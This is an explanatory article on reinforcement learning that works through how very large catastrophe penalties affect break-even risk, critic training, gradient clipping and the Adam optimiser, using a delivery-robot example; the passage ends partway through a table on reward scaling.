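# Very large catastrophe penalties in reinforcement learning: value estimation, training instability and lost severity

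## What is a catastrophe penalty, and how does a learning agent turn it into a value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. Designers use negative rewards to steer agents away from harm. For a disaster, they often choose a negative reward far larger in magnitude than any reward for ordinary work. This is a catastrophe penalty, and C denotes its size. In theory, an agent that maximises reward will avoid the disaster if C is large enough. In practice, the agent relies on learned estimates of reward, and an extreme penalty can distort those estimates or have almost no effect on them.

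Many penalties used in practice are modest. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that collects empty cans and receives a "large and negative" reward if its battery runs flat. In their worked version, the reward is 1 for a can and -3 for a flat battery. In *Cliff Walking*, a practice task from the widely used software library Gymnasium, the reward is -1 for each step and -100 for stepping into the cliff. Two simulated driving projects use ratios well below 100 to 1. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and a penalty of at most 2, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second. They draw the penalty at random for each agent to get a varied population of drivers, and the harsher settings also end the drive, which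 forfeits all later rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1.0 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. The episode continues after a collision, so a car that hits one other car and still reaches the goal has a net reward of 0.25. A designer who tried to weigh a real injury against a delivered parcel would end up with a ratio in the thousands or higher.

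### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. Most of the theory assumes that the task is a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow:

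G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10,000 that arrives on the twelfth step counts for about 8,950. Setting γ = 1 removes discounting, which works as long as every episode (one trip, one game) ends. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen.

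Sutton and Barto state the assumption behind all this as the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. A catastrophe penalty relies heavily on that assumption because it puts a disaster and a parcel on the same scale, so the agent may still cause the disaster if the expected reward is large enough. In *Trial without Error*, a study of human oversight of game-playing agents, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) define a catastrophic action more strictly, as one that a human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They class driving slowly as merely sub-optimal and hitting a pedestrian as catastrophic. A finite penalty can't fully express this definition, and the closest a reward can come is a penalty so large that no gain outweighs it.

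Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so only the ratios between rewards affect the choice of policy. A designer can therefore express the intended severity of a catastrophe, or how bad it is meant to be, only relative to ordinary rewards.

### The delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might choose between two routes at the start of each trip. The safe route earns ten rewards of +1, one for each delivery. The short route leaves time for twelve deliveries, but with probability 0.001 the trip ends in a collision, which adds −C to the twelve already earned. Rewards are not discounted, and C is 10,000.

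| Route | Ordinary trip | Trip with a collision | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | does not occur | 10 |
| Short | 12 | −9,988 | 12 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 2 |

The safe route is better by 8, though the short route would be better if C were below 2,000. No single short trip returns the average of 2. On 999 short trips in 1,000, the robot does better than it would have on the safe route, and the remaining trip is the only reason to avoid the short route.

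*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) is an early description of how an event can greatly affect an agent's prospects yet happen too rarely for its effect to be estimated accurately. About nine in ten batches of 100 short trips contain no collision. The paper's examples include failing network links and a robot rolled over by a gust of wind, and in its model the agent's actions don't influence whether the event happens. The delivery robot, however, runs the risk only if it chooses a route that carries it.

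A collision can be a catastrophe even if the policy that risks it is not catastrophic. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure an agent's expected return against two reference points. The first is the value that people would get with no agent deployed, and performance below it is detrimental. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer performance falls to this second value, the more catastrophic it is. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. If a robot left in its depot is worth 0, then always taking the short route, worth 2, is suboptimal but still beneficial by this measure. It becomes detrimental only when C exceeds 12,000. The agent learns from the average over trips, which can look tolerable even when one trip in a thousand is a disaster.

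### From rewards to values

A value function gives the expected return from a given point onwards under a policy. V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. At the junction where the robot chooses, Q is 10 for the safe route and 2 for the short one. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The two are easy to confuse when penalties are rare, because the 10,000 penalty in the reward function lowers the short route's value by only 10.

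The agent has to learn these values from experience. In a small task it can keep a table with an average for each state. In a large one it trains a neural network to predict them, and this learned predictor is the critic. The plainest training method, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the trip is over and moves the prediction towards the return that actually followed. Most methods do not wait. After a single step from state s to state s′ with reward r, they form a target

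y = r + γ·V(s′)

and move the prediction a little way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η·(y − V(s))

The learning rate η is a small number, and the difference y − V(s) is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the robot has three safe deliveries left and the critic predicts 2.5 for that state and 2 for the next. The target is 1 + 2 = 3, the error is 0.5, and with η = 0.1 the prediction rises to 2.55. When a trip ends, there is no next state, so the next-state value is set to zero. A collision on the last delivery therefore produces a target of 1 − 10,000 = −9,999.

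Building the target from the critic's own next prediction is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step, and its targets vary less than full returns do, but they are biased while the predictions are still wrong. With bootstrapping, the −10,000 penalty lowers the value of the junction, twelve steps before the collision, only through the predictions for the states in between.

When the critic predicts Q, a common target is that of Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at the next step:

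y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

With a neural network, each update to the prediction for s also shifts the prediction for s′, and with it the target. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likens this to a network chasing its own tail. Predictions can grow without limit when training combines a function approximator such as a neural network, bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one being trained. The usual remedy is a target network, an older copy of the critic that computes the targets while the current critic learns. Some programs refresh the copy at intervals, while others blend it with the current critic at each step, with the old weights making up about 99.9% of the blend.

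The training data typically come from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′). At each update, the program draws a random batch from the buffer and reduces the average squared error, (y − Q(s, a))², over that batch. The agent can use each transition many times, and consecutive steps of one trip no longer dominate an update. For the delivery robot, a single recorded collision is stored among thousands of ordinary transitions and affects training only when a batch includes it.

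### From values to behaviour

Some agents simply take the action with the highest predicted Q. Others adjust the policy itself, whose parameters are θ, by a policy gradient:

θ ← θ + η·A·∇log π(a|s)

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change of θ makes action a more likely. The factor A in front of it is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting V(s) reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average. In an actor-critic method, the policy is the actor, and the critic's temporal-difference error is often used to estimate A.

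If the robot currently takes each route half the time, the junction is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6. The safe route has an advantage of +4 and the short route −4, so the policy should shift towards the safe route. But the robot learns from individual trips. An ordinary short trip has an advantage of 12 − 6 = +6, which makes the policy more likely to choose the short route. A collision has an advantage of −9,988 − 6 = −9,994. The probability-weighted average of the two is the correct −4, but it would turn positive if the collision penalty were reduced enough.

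### Where the severity sits

The collision's severity can therefore be represented in the reward function, the critic's learned values, and the size of the updates. Anyone can check the intended severity, such as a penalty of −10,000, by reading the reward function's code. The critic's values and the updates have their own effective severity, the penalty size they actually reflect, which may differ from the intended one.

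Without collisions, the short route would be worth 12. If the critic values it at 2, and the collision probability is 0.001, that value reflects a penalty of (12 − 2)/0.001 = 10,000. If the critic values the route at 11 instead, the effective severity is (12 − 11)/0.001 = 1,000. The robot then chooses the short route, because 11 is higher than the longer route's value of 10, even though the reward function hasn't changed. The error of 9 in the value is tiny compared with the penalty of 10,000, but it is enough to change the robot's choice.

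Updates can lose the severity of a catastrophe even when the values are right. Suppose the training program limits every advantage to between −10 and +10 as a safeguard. The collision's advantage of −9,994 becomes −10, the same as if the penalty had been 16. The short route's average advantage is then 0.999 × 6 − 0.001 × 10, or about +5.98, so training makes this dangerous route more likely. Reward clipping, which limits each reward to between −1 and +1 before the agent learns from it, distorts both the values and the updates, even though the designer's code still sets the collision reward to −10,000.

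Saunders and colleagues tested a comparison agent on Atari games, with catastrophe penalties that exceeded the best return by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so that causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but their rate did not appear to fall to zero. In Pong, the researchers found that this happened because the agent forgot how bad catastrophes were and had to cause one now and then to relearn it. This is good evidence that a correct reward function is not enough to eliminate catastrophes, but it does not show that the size of the penalty was the cause. The researchers comment on size only briefly, when discussing a third game, Space Invaders. Their learning method clipped rewards there, which ruled out a penalty larger than the return, and a footnote adds that deep reinforcement learning will not always deal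 easily with rewards that are extreme outliers.

PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a guide for users of its reinforcement learning library, also recommends generally keeping rewards between −1 and 1, because large rewards dominate small ones and can make the critic's targets huge. The robot's designer could comply by dividing every reward by 10,000. This would preserve the ratio of the penalty to the delivery reward, but each delivery would earn 0.0001 and the gap between the two routes would shrink from 8 to 0.0008. The critic would have to resolve that gap while a collision still produced a target near −1. Alternatively, the designer could cut the penalty to 1 and leave the delivery reward unchanged, which would make the short route worth 11.999.

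## How large does the penalty have to be?

A penalty of 10,000 keeps the delivery robot on the safe route, but so would any penalty above 2,000. That threshold is the break-even penalty, the size at which a risky and a safe choice have the same expected return. Suppose the risky choice earns G_risky on average from ordinary rewards and ends in catastrophe with probability p_risky, while the safe choice has G_safe and p_safe. The two are equally good when

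G_risky − p_risky·C = G_safe − p_safe·C

and solving for C gives the break-even penalty:

C* = (G_risky − G_safe) / (p_risky − p_safe)

The top line is the reward gained by taking the risk, and the bottom line is the added probability of catastrophe. For the robot, C* is (12 − 10)/0.001 = 2,000. If collisions on the short route become rarer and nothing else changes, the break-even penalty grows without limit:

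| Collision probability on the short route | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 20,000,000 |

This is why designers choose very large penalties. The break-even penalty depends on the added risk rather than the total risk, so it can be high even when collisions are fairly common. If the safe route had its own collision probability of 0.0009, the added risk would be 0.0001 and the break-even penalty would be 20,000.

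A designer can set the penalty to match the harm of a collision or to make the robot take the preferred route, and these two aims can require different penalties. Suppose a collision is as bad as losing 10,000 deliveries, and its probability falls to one in a million. The short route is then worth 11.99 and is the better choice. Only a penalty above 2,000,000 would make the robot avoid it, which is more than 200 times the actual harm.

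If the penalty is below 2,000, the best policy always takes the short route, and if it is above 2,000, the best policy never does. At exactly 2,000, every mixture of the two routes is equally good. A designer who would accept one collision in 2,000 trips might want the robot to take the short route half the time, but no penalty makes that the single best policy. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the permitted risk allows the dangerous action one time in ten. Only a penalty of 10 makes that frequency optimal, but it makes every other frequency optimal too, including always taking the dangerous action. They conclude that penalties alone suit tasks where the goal is no failures at all, but not tasks that allow some risk.

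### Crash rates implied by driving rewards

The formula also gives the highest collision risk that a given penalty allows. With C at 10,000, the robot should take the short route whenever that route causes fewer than one collision in 5,000 trips.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, a car that completes its trip, and a car that crashes halfway. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those, the reward function ranked the crash above staying parked. For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected return.

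Even the strictest of the nine papers' reward functions would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of sober teenagers by 37, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, but a gap of 2,000 times leaves plenty of room for error.

If a parked car earns nothing and driving earns a fixed reward per kilometre, the tolerated distance per crash is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty equal to the reward for driving a million kilometres.

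One objection is that such a penalty would stop the agent from learning to drive. Early in training it drives badly, so it may correctly learn that staying parked is better, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The second approach ends with the right penalty, but the agent spends part of its training under one known to be too low.

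### Delay and discounting

If the agent discounts later rewards, a penalty that arrives late has to be larger to have the same effect. This matters when an action makes a disaster unavoidable some time before it happens, as when a car is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian ahead.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty for this case. They assume that actions have certain outcomes, that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an unavoidable disaster happens within H steps. After the disaster the agent can do nothing more and pays a cost c at every step, forever. The safe action always has the higher value if

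c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The bound in the proof is the value of c above which a doomed agent's best possible return is lower than a safe agent's worst. The doomed agent's best case is to receive r_max for H steps and −c at every step after that, for a discounted return of (r_max(1 − γ^H) − cγ^H)/(1 − γ). The safe agent's worst case is to receive r_min at every step, for a discounted return of r_min/(1 − γ).

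Because the agent pays c at every step, the cost is equivalent to a single penalty of c/(1 − γ) when the disaster happens. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives these sizes:

| Discount factor γ | Steps to disaster H | Cost per step c | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

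Most of these penalties are modest because the bound doesn't include the probability of disaster. An action either leads to disaster or doesn't, so the penalty doesn't have to compensate for a low probability. The penalty becomes enormous only when the disaster lies far beyond the agent's effective horizon.

Massiani and colleagues reach a similar result for a single penalty. If outcomes are certain and there is a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to happen, some finite penalty is always enough, and any larger one leaves the best policy unchanged. The sufficient penalty again grows exponentially with this delay. They therefore advise penalising the earlier of two linked failures. For the speeding car, that would mean applying the penalty when it can no longer stop rather than when it hits someone.

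A penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect how fast the agent finds it. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots to move forward without falling over or hitting their heads. When they set the penalty c to larger values by hand, the robots had fewer accidents but learned to earn reward more slowly.

Chance outcomes are harder to handle. An appendix to the same paper sketches an extension in which an action counts as safe if its probability of disaster is below p. It assumes that any other action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting condition on the penalty c divides by qγ^H − p, but the paper notes that q cannot exceed p, so the divisor is negative. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty then satisfies the condition. The difficulty follows from the break-even formula, because one action may lie just below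 p and another just above it, which makes the added probability of disaster arbitrarily small.

It also matters whether the bound is applied to the reward for one step or to a value, which sums discounted rewards over many steps. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reuses the bound for agents that learn from recorded data. The paper caps the critic's value for unsafe actions at this number, although its proof treats the number as a penalty per step. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the cap is −1.11, but a safe action could be worth as little as −100, so the cap does not guarantee that the critic prefers the safe action.

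### The Minmax penalty

The break-even formula needs the gain and the added risk of each choice, which designers rarely know. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the ordinary rewards are, as long as they lie between R_MIN and R_MAX. They consider undiscounted tasks that finish in either a safe or an unsafe end state, and they call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of finishing in an unsafe one. Their Minmax penalty is the reward

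min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/κ}

for entering an unsafe state. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over every starting state and every policy that is sure to finish. The controllability κ (written C in the paper) measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two policies, find the state where their probabilities of finishing safely differ most. The smallest such difference over all pairs of policies is κ. It is 1 if outcomes are certain and falls towards 0 as chance takes over.

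The formula is a worst-case version of the break-even penalty. It replaces the actual gain from taking a risk with the largest reward difference that could build up over an episode, and the actual added risk with the smallest difference in risk between any two policies. For the delivery robot, with rewards between 0 and 1 per delivery, D is 12 and κ is 0.001, so the Minmax penalty is 12,000, six times the break-even penalty. Taken literally, the definition makes κ zero whenever two policies differ only in a choice that doesn't affect safety, so the formula works only if such pairs are excluded.

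Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s₀ and should reach the goal s₃ through s₂, avoiding the unsafe state s₁. In s₀, one action leads to s₂ and the other to s₁, but with probability f the chosen action has the other's effect. From s₂, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − f, and otherwise the agent stays in s₂. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that entering s₁ gives the penalty instead.

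If f is 0, the safe path costs 2, so any penalty above 2 makes it the better choice. For f below 0.5, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1 − 2f, which gives a Minmax penalty of 2/(1 − 2f). Comparing the expected returns of the two actions directly gives a break-even penalty of only 1 + 1/(1 − f):

| f | Break-even penalty | Minmax penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
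| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 100 |

As f approaches 0.5, the two actions become almost equally risky, and the Minmax penalty grows without limit. The break-even penalty stays below 3 because the gain from the risky action shrinks as fast as the added risk does.

Part (i) of the paper's Theorem 1 states that any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe for every reward function in the range, which is consistent with the chain. Part (ii) states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function. This can't be right, because with f at 0.25, the optimal policy is safe with a penalty of 3, even though the Minmax penalty is 4. The paper's own plots are also evidence against part (ii), since a penalty of 1/κ, about half the Minmax penalty, was still enough with f close to 0.5.

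In a simpler counterexample, the robot's short route leaves time for only eight deliveries, so the robot would avoid it with no penalty at all. Massiani and colleagues show that the required penalty also depends on the rewards in a simulation where a satellite must reach a stable orbit. When they rewarded only success, any penalty above zero was enough. The required penalty rose to 111 when they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, and to 136 when they instead penalised high speeds and use of the thruster.

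Part (ii) might mean only that, for any smaller penalty, at least one reward function in the range leads to an unsafe policy. This weaker claim also fails in the chain. When f is 0.25, even the rewards between −1 and 0 that most favour the unsafe policy raise the break-even penalty only to 2.83. The Minmax penalty is therefore large enough, but it is not the smallest penalty that works.

In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) redefine the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works for all task rewards, and use D and κ only to give a lower and an upper bound on it. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large tasks in general is unlikely to exist.

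### Learning the penalty from value estimates

The algorithm in the 2023 paper sets the penalty without measuring D or κ. During training, the agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest state values its critic has predicted, all starting at 0. The penalty is the lowest value minus the highest value, or the lowest reward if that is more negative. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the penalty. The algorithm uses the difference in values in place of (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D and assumes κ is 1. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the gap between the highest and lowest values as the penalty and point out that this adds no settings to tune.

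Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid with a goal worth +1, a reward of −0.1 per step and a patch of lava near the start. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the agent's own. They compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 over 10,000 episodes, averaging 70 runs. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The learned penalty also grew when they made random actions more frequent. But the largest penalty in this test was five times the reward for reaching the goal, so the test doesn't show what happens at ratios in the thousands.

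They then used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In one version, hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared the learned penalty with TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and with two methods that measure accidents separately from reward and limit them. The robots trained with the learned penalty failed far less often than the others, but they earned lower returns. Plain TRPO kept the −1 penalty, so the result supports the claim that −1 was too small more than the claim that the learned penalty was the right size. In another version, episodes continued after a hit, which breaks the theory's assumptions. The learned penalty still reduced unsafe behaviour in that version, but the robot struggled to complete its task.

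The algorithm relies on accidents to correct for leaving out κ. Each accident lowers some of the critic's values, which widens the gap between its highest and lowest values and raises the next penalty. This can work in a grid where the agent often slips into lava, but the penalty grows little when disasters are rare. The delivery robot's values would at first run from about 0 to 12, so its penalty would be 12. Suppose it keeps a table of values, always takes the short route and has a learning rate of 0.1. One collision would lower the value of the state just before it from 1 to about −0.3, and hundreds of ordinary trips would restore that value before the next collision. The penalty would settle at about 12.3, but the robot needs one above 2,000.

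## What does one huge penalty do to the critic's training?

Training a critic is a form of regression, which means fitting a function to pairs of inputs and target numbers. Nearly all of the delivery robot's targets lie between 0 and 12, but a collision on the last delivery produces a target of −9,999. The same update rule applies to all of them.

### One update with an error of 10,000

The usual loss for one example is half the squared error:

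L = ½(y − Q)²

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, changes the critic's weights θ by

θ ← θ + η·(y − Q)·∇Q

where ∇Q lists how much the prediction rises for a small increase in each weight. The loss grows with the square of the error, but the update grows only in proportion to it. If ∇Q has length 1 and the learning rate η is 0.001, an ordinary example and a collision compare like this:

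| | Ordinary delivery | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 2 | −9,999 |
| Error | 1 | −10,000 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 50,000,000 |
| Change in the prediction | 0.001 | −10 |

The critic needs this large pull to learn the right average. Suppose all of the short route's collisions happen on the last delivery. The state just before that delivery is then worth 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9. At that value, 999 ordinary trips each produce an error of +10 and one collision produces an error of −9,990, so the pulls cancel. Anything that limits the collision's pull changes the value at which they cancel.

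A neural network adds a difficulty, because ∇Q accurately predicts the change in the network's output only when the weights change slightly. Consider a critic with two weights, u in the lower layer and w in the top layer, whose prediction is w·u. With u = 0.5 and w = 2, it predicts 1. An ordinary target of 2 changes the weights to 0.502 and 2.0005, and the prediction rises to 1.004. From the same starting weights, the collision's target changes them to −19.5 and −3, and the prediction becomes +58.5. The update should have lowered the prediction, but it made both weights negative, so their product is positive. A second update on the same collision raises the prediction to about 2,060.

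Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) say in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that large updates can harm deep networks for this reason. They also argue that if all targets double, the update to the lower layer quadruples "for no clear reason", since the top layer already provides the right scale. The update to the lower weight u is the error multiplied by η and by the top weight w. When the targets double, the errors double, and so does the w that the critic needs to produce such large predictions.

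At the first collision, the top weights are still small, so the lower layers receive an update 10,000 times the ordinary size rather than 100 million times. The quadratic growth applies only once the critic has learned to predict values near −10,000, for instance in a state where the robot is already sliding into a wall. Even an ordinary error of 1 then moves the lower layers further than before, because it is multiplied by the larger top weights.

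Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a rare huge target in a regression task with no agent. A small network learned to output the value of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every 1,000th example had the target 65,535. Plain SGD worked best with a learning rate of about 0.0003, which was low enough to keep training stable when the huge target appeared but so low that the network learned almost nothing in between. With PopArt, their own remedy, the best learning rate was ten times higher. The huge target was only about 130 times the average ordinary target, and it appeared as often as the robot's collisions do on the short route.

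### One collision in a batch of 32

In a batch of 32 with one collision, the collision contributes 10,000/32, or about 312, to the average gradient. The other 31 examples together contribute at most 31/32, even if their gradients all point in the same direction. The collision supplies at least 99.7% of the gradient, so the critic learns almost nothing about deliveries from that update.

A common safeguard is to clip the gradient's norm, meaning its overall length. If the averaged gradient g is longer than a limit g_max, the program shrinks it to that length:

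g ← g · min(1, g_max/‖g‖)

*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) sets the limit at 10 for DQN (deep Q-network, a neural form of Q-learning) and at 0.5 for two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO, in tests of how learning methods cope with different reward scales. With a limit of 10, the program multiplies the robot's collision batch by 0.032, which keeps the weights from jumping but shrinks the contribution of the 31 ordinary examples by the same factor. With a limit of 0.5, the factor is 0.0016.

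Clipping the norm also changes what the critic eventually learns. With a limit of 10, any penalty above about 320 produces a step of the same length, because 320/32 = 10. Suppose the state before the last delivery has a weight of its own and training uses SGD. One collision pulls its value V down by 10 units of gradient, and 999 ordinary visits each pull it up by (1 − V)/32. These balance at V = 0.68:

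| Limit on the gradient's norm | Learned value of the state | Effective severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.68 | about 320 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | about 16 |

The effective severity is roughly the limit multiplied by the batch size. In both clipped cases it falls below the break-even penalty of 2,000, so the robot takes the short route even though the program has never clipped a reward.

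### Spill-over to similar states

Because a network uses the same weights for every state, a small SGD step on state x also changes the prediction for another state x′, by about

η·(y − Q(x))·∇Q(x)·∇Q(x′)

The product of the two gradients is the neural tangent kernel, a standard measure of how strongly a network generalises from one input to another. If the kernel is a tenth as large between x and the similar state as between x and itself, the similar state's value estimate changes by 10% as much as x's. An ordinary error of 1 then changes the similar state's estimate by 0.0001, while the collision changes it by −1.

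A shift of 1 can reverse the ranking of ordinary actions. On the safe route, the robot might choose between two streets leading to states worth 6 and 5.5. If the better state resembles the scene of the collision, its predicted value drops to 5 and the robot picks the other street. Ordinary updates would need about 700 visits to the better state to make the two predictions equal again. Because the robot now rarely goes there, the error can last much longer than 700 trips.

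These figures assume the program trains on the collision alone. Averaging over a batch of 32 reduces the two changes to −0.31 and −0.03. But a replay buffer supplies the same collision more than once. With Luo's DQN settings, which make one update every four steps, each stored transition enters about eight updates on average before newer data replaces it.

Some spill-over is useful, since a robot that has hit one wall should be wary of the next. But the network may treat two situations as similar when one is much more dangerous than the other. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, where they trained critics to give very low values to actions that a robot cannot physically perform. To protect the predictions for feasible actions, they left a wide gap between feasible and penalised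 actions, placing the penalised ones 100 to 1,000 times beyond the feasible limits. A designer can leave such a gap when the penalised actions are imaginary, but not between real collisions and near misses, which often differ by a few centimetres.

The same researchers found that larger targets can reduce spill-over. They trained a small network on targets proportional to the distance from a central point, using data from only part of the area. When they multiplied the targets by 100, the network treated points outside the data as less similar to points inside it. This benefit required layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within the network. The experiment scaled every target by the same factor, so the result may not apply to a single outlier among small targets.

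### What Adam does with a spike

Most deep reinforcement learning programs use a more elaborate optimiser than SGD. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, tried plain SGD in an Atari agent and found that it played at about the level of random moves, whatever the learning rate. Their main agent used Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to give each weight its own step size. For a weight with gradient g, Adam with its default settings computes

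m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

θ ← θ − η·m/√v

(This leaves out a correction for the start of training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The first line is a running average of recent gradients, and the second is a much slower running average of their squares. Because Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, multiplying every gradient by the same number doesn't change the step.

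Suppose a weight's ordinary gradients are about 1 in size and vary in sign, so that v is about 1 and the average m is near 0. A collision then produces a gradient of 10,000. This raises m to 1,000 and v to about 100,000, so the weight moves by 1,000/√100,000, or 3.16 learning rates. A gradient of 1,000,000 would move it by the same amount, because m and √v would grow by the same factor.

The divisor √v stays high after the collision. It is now about 316, so an ordinary gradient moves the weight 316 times less than before, and v shrinks by only 0.1% per step:

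| Size of the spike | First step, in learning rates | Factor by which ordinary updates shrink | Steps until they regain half their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 | 10,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 31,600 | 19,600 |

A larger penalty therefore barely changes the step that the collision causes, but it slows all other learning for longer. With a spike of 10,000, the total movement lost equals about 10,000 ordinary steps. Averaging over a batch of 32 reduces this effect. If the ordinary errors vary in sign, the spike is then about 1,800 times the size of an ordinary batch gradient, and ordinary updates shrink by a factor of 56.

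The collision continues to affect the weight after the first step because m takes time to fade. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that Adam continues to move a weight after the gradient has returned to zero. With the default settings, each later step is about 0.9 times the one before, so the total movement is about 32 learning rates. At η = 0.001, this is 0.032, whereas a single SGD update would have moved the weight by 10.

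Adam limits how far each weight moves, but a prediction depends on many weights at once, so a large network's predictions can still shift noticeably after one collision. If 10,000 weights share the gradient equally and each moves by 0.032 in the direction that lowers the prediction, the prediction falls by about 3.2. With a million weights, it falls by about 32.

Adam also gives collisions less weight relative to ordinary trips, because a collision always enlarges its own divisor, while an ordinary update long after a collision has a smaller one. Suppose again that the critic has a separate weight for the state before the last delivery, and that collisions reach it at random, on average once every N updates. If the penalty is very large, the learning rate is small and N is well below 2,000, the effective severity is about C·(1 − N/2,000). With one trip per update, N is 1,000 and the effective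 severity is about 5,000, which still exceeds the break-even penalty. If collisions came only once in 10,000 updates, a few percent of the penalty would remain. Larger batches preserve more of the penalty, because a greater share of updates then includes a collision.

A run of large gradients can cause larger steps in Adam than a single spike. Kingma and Ba's upper limit of 3.16 learning rates per step, with the default settings, holds only for an isolated gradient. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) analyses a gradient that jumps to a much higher level and stays there, as can happen when a program refreshes its target network. Under its formula, the first step is also 3.16 learning rates, but the steps then grow to a peak of about 6.6 on the twelfth. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proves that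 the limit is 10 learning rates for any history of gradients.

Ellis and colleagues propose resetting Adam's step count whenever the targets change, so that its start-of-training correction applies again. On ten Atari games, this raised a DQN agent's score from 28.8% to 65.7% of human level. They didn't study catastrophe penalties, but the gain suggests that sudden changes in gradient size substantially reduce these agents' performance.

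### Multiplying every reward by 1,000

Luo tested the effect of reward scale in Catch, a small game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. He multiplied all the rewards by a constant, trained A2C agents with 12 random seeds for 116,000 steps each, and divided the constant out before scoring them. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Reward multiplier | A2C's score |
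|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |

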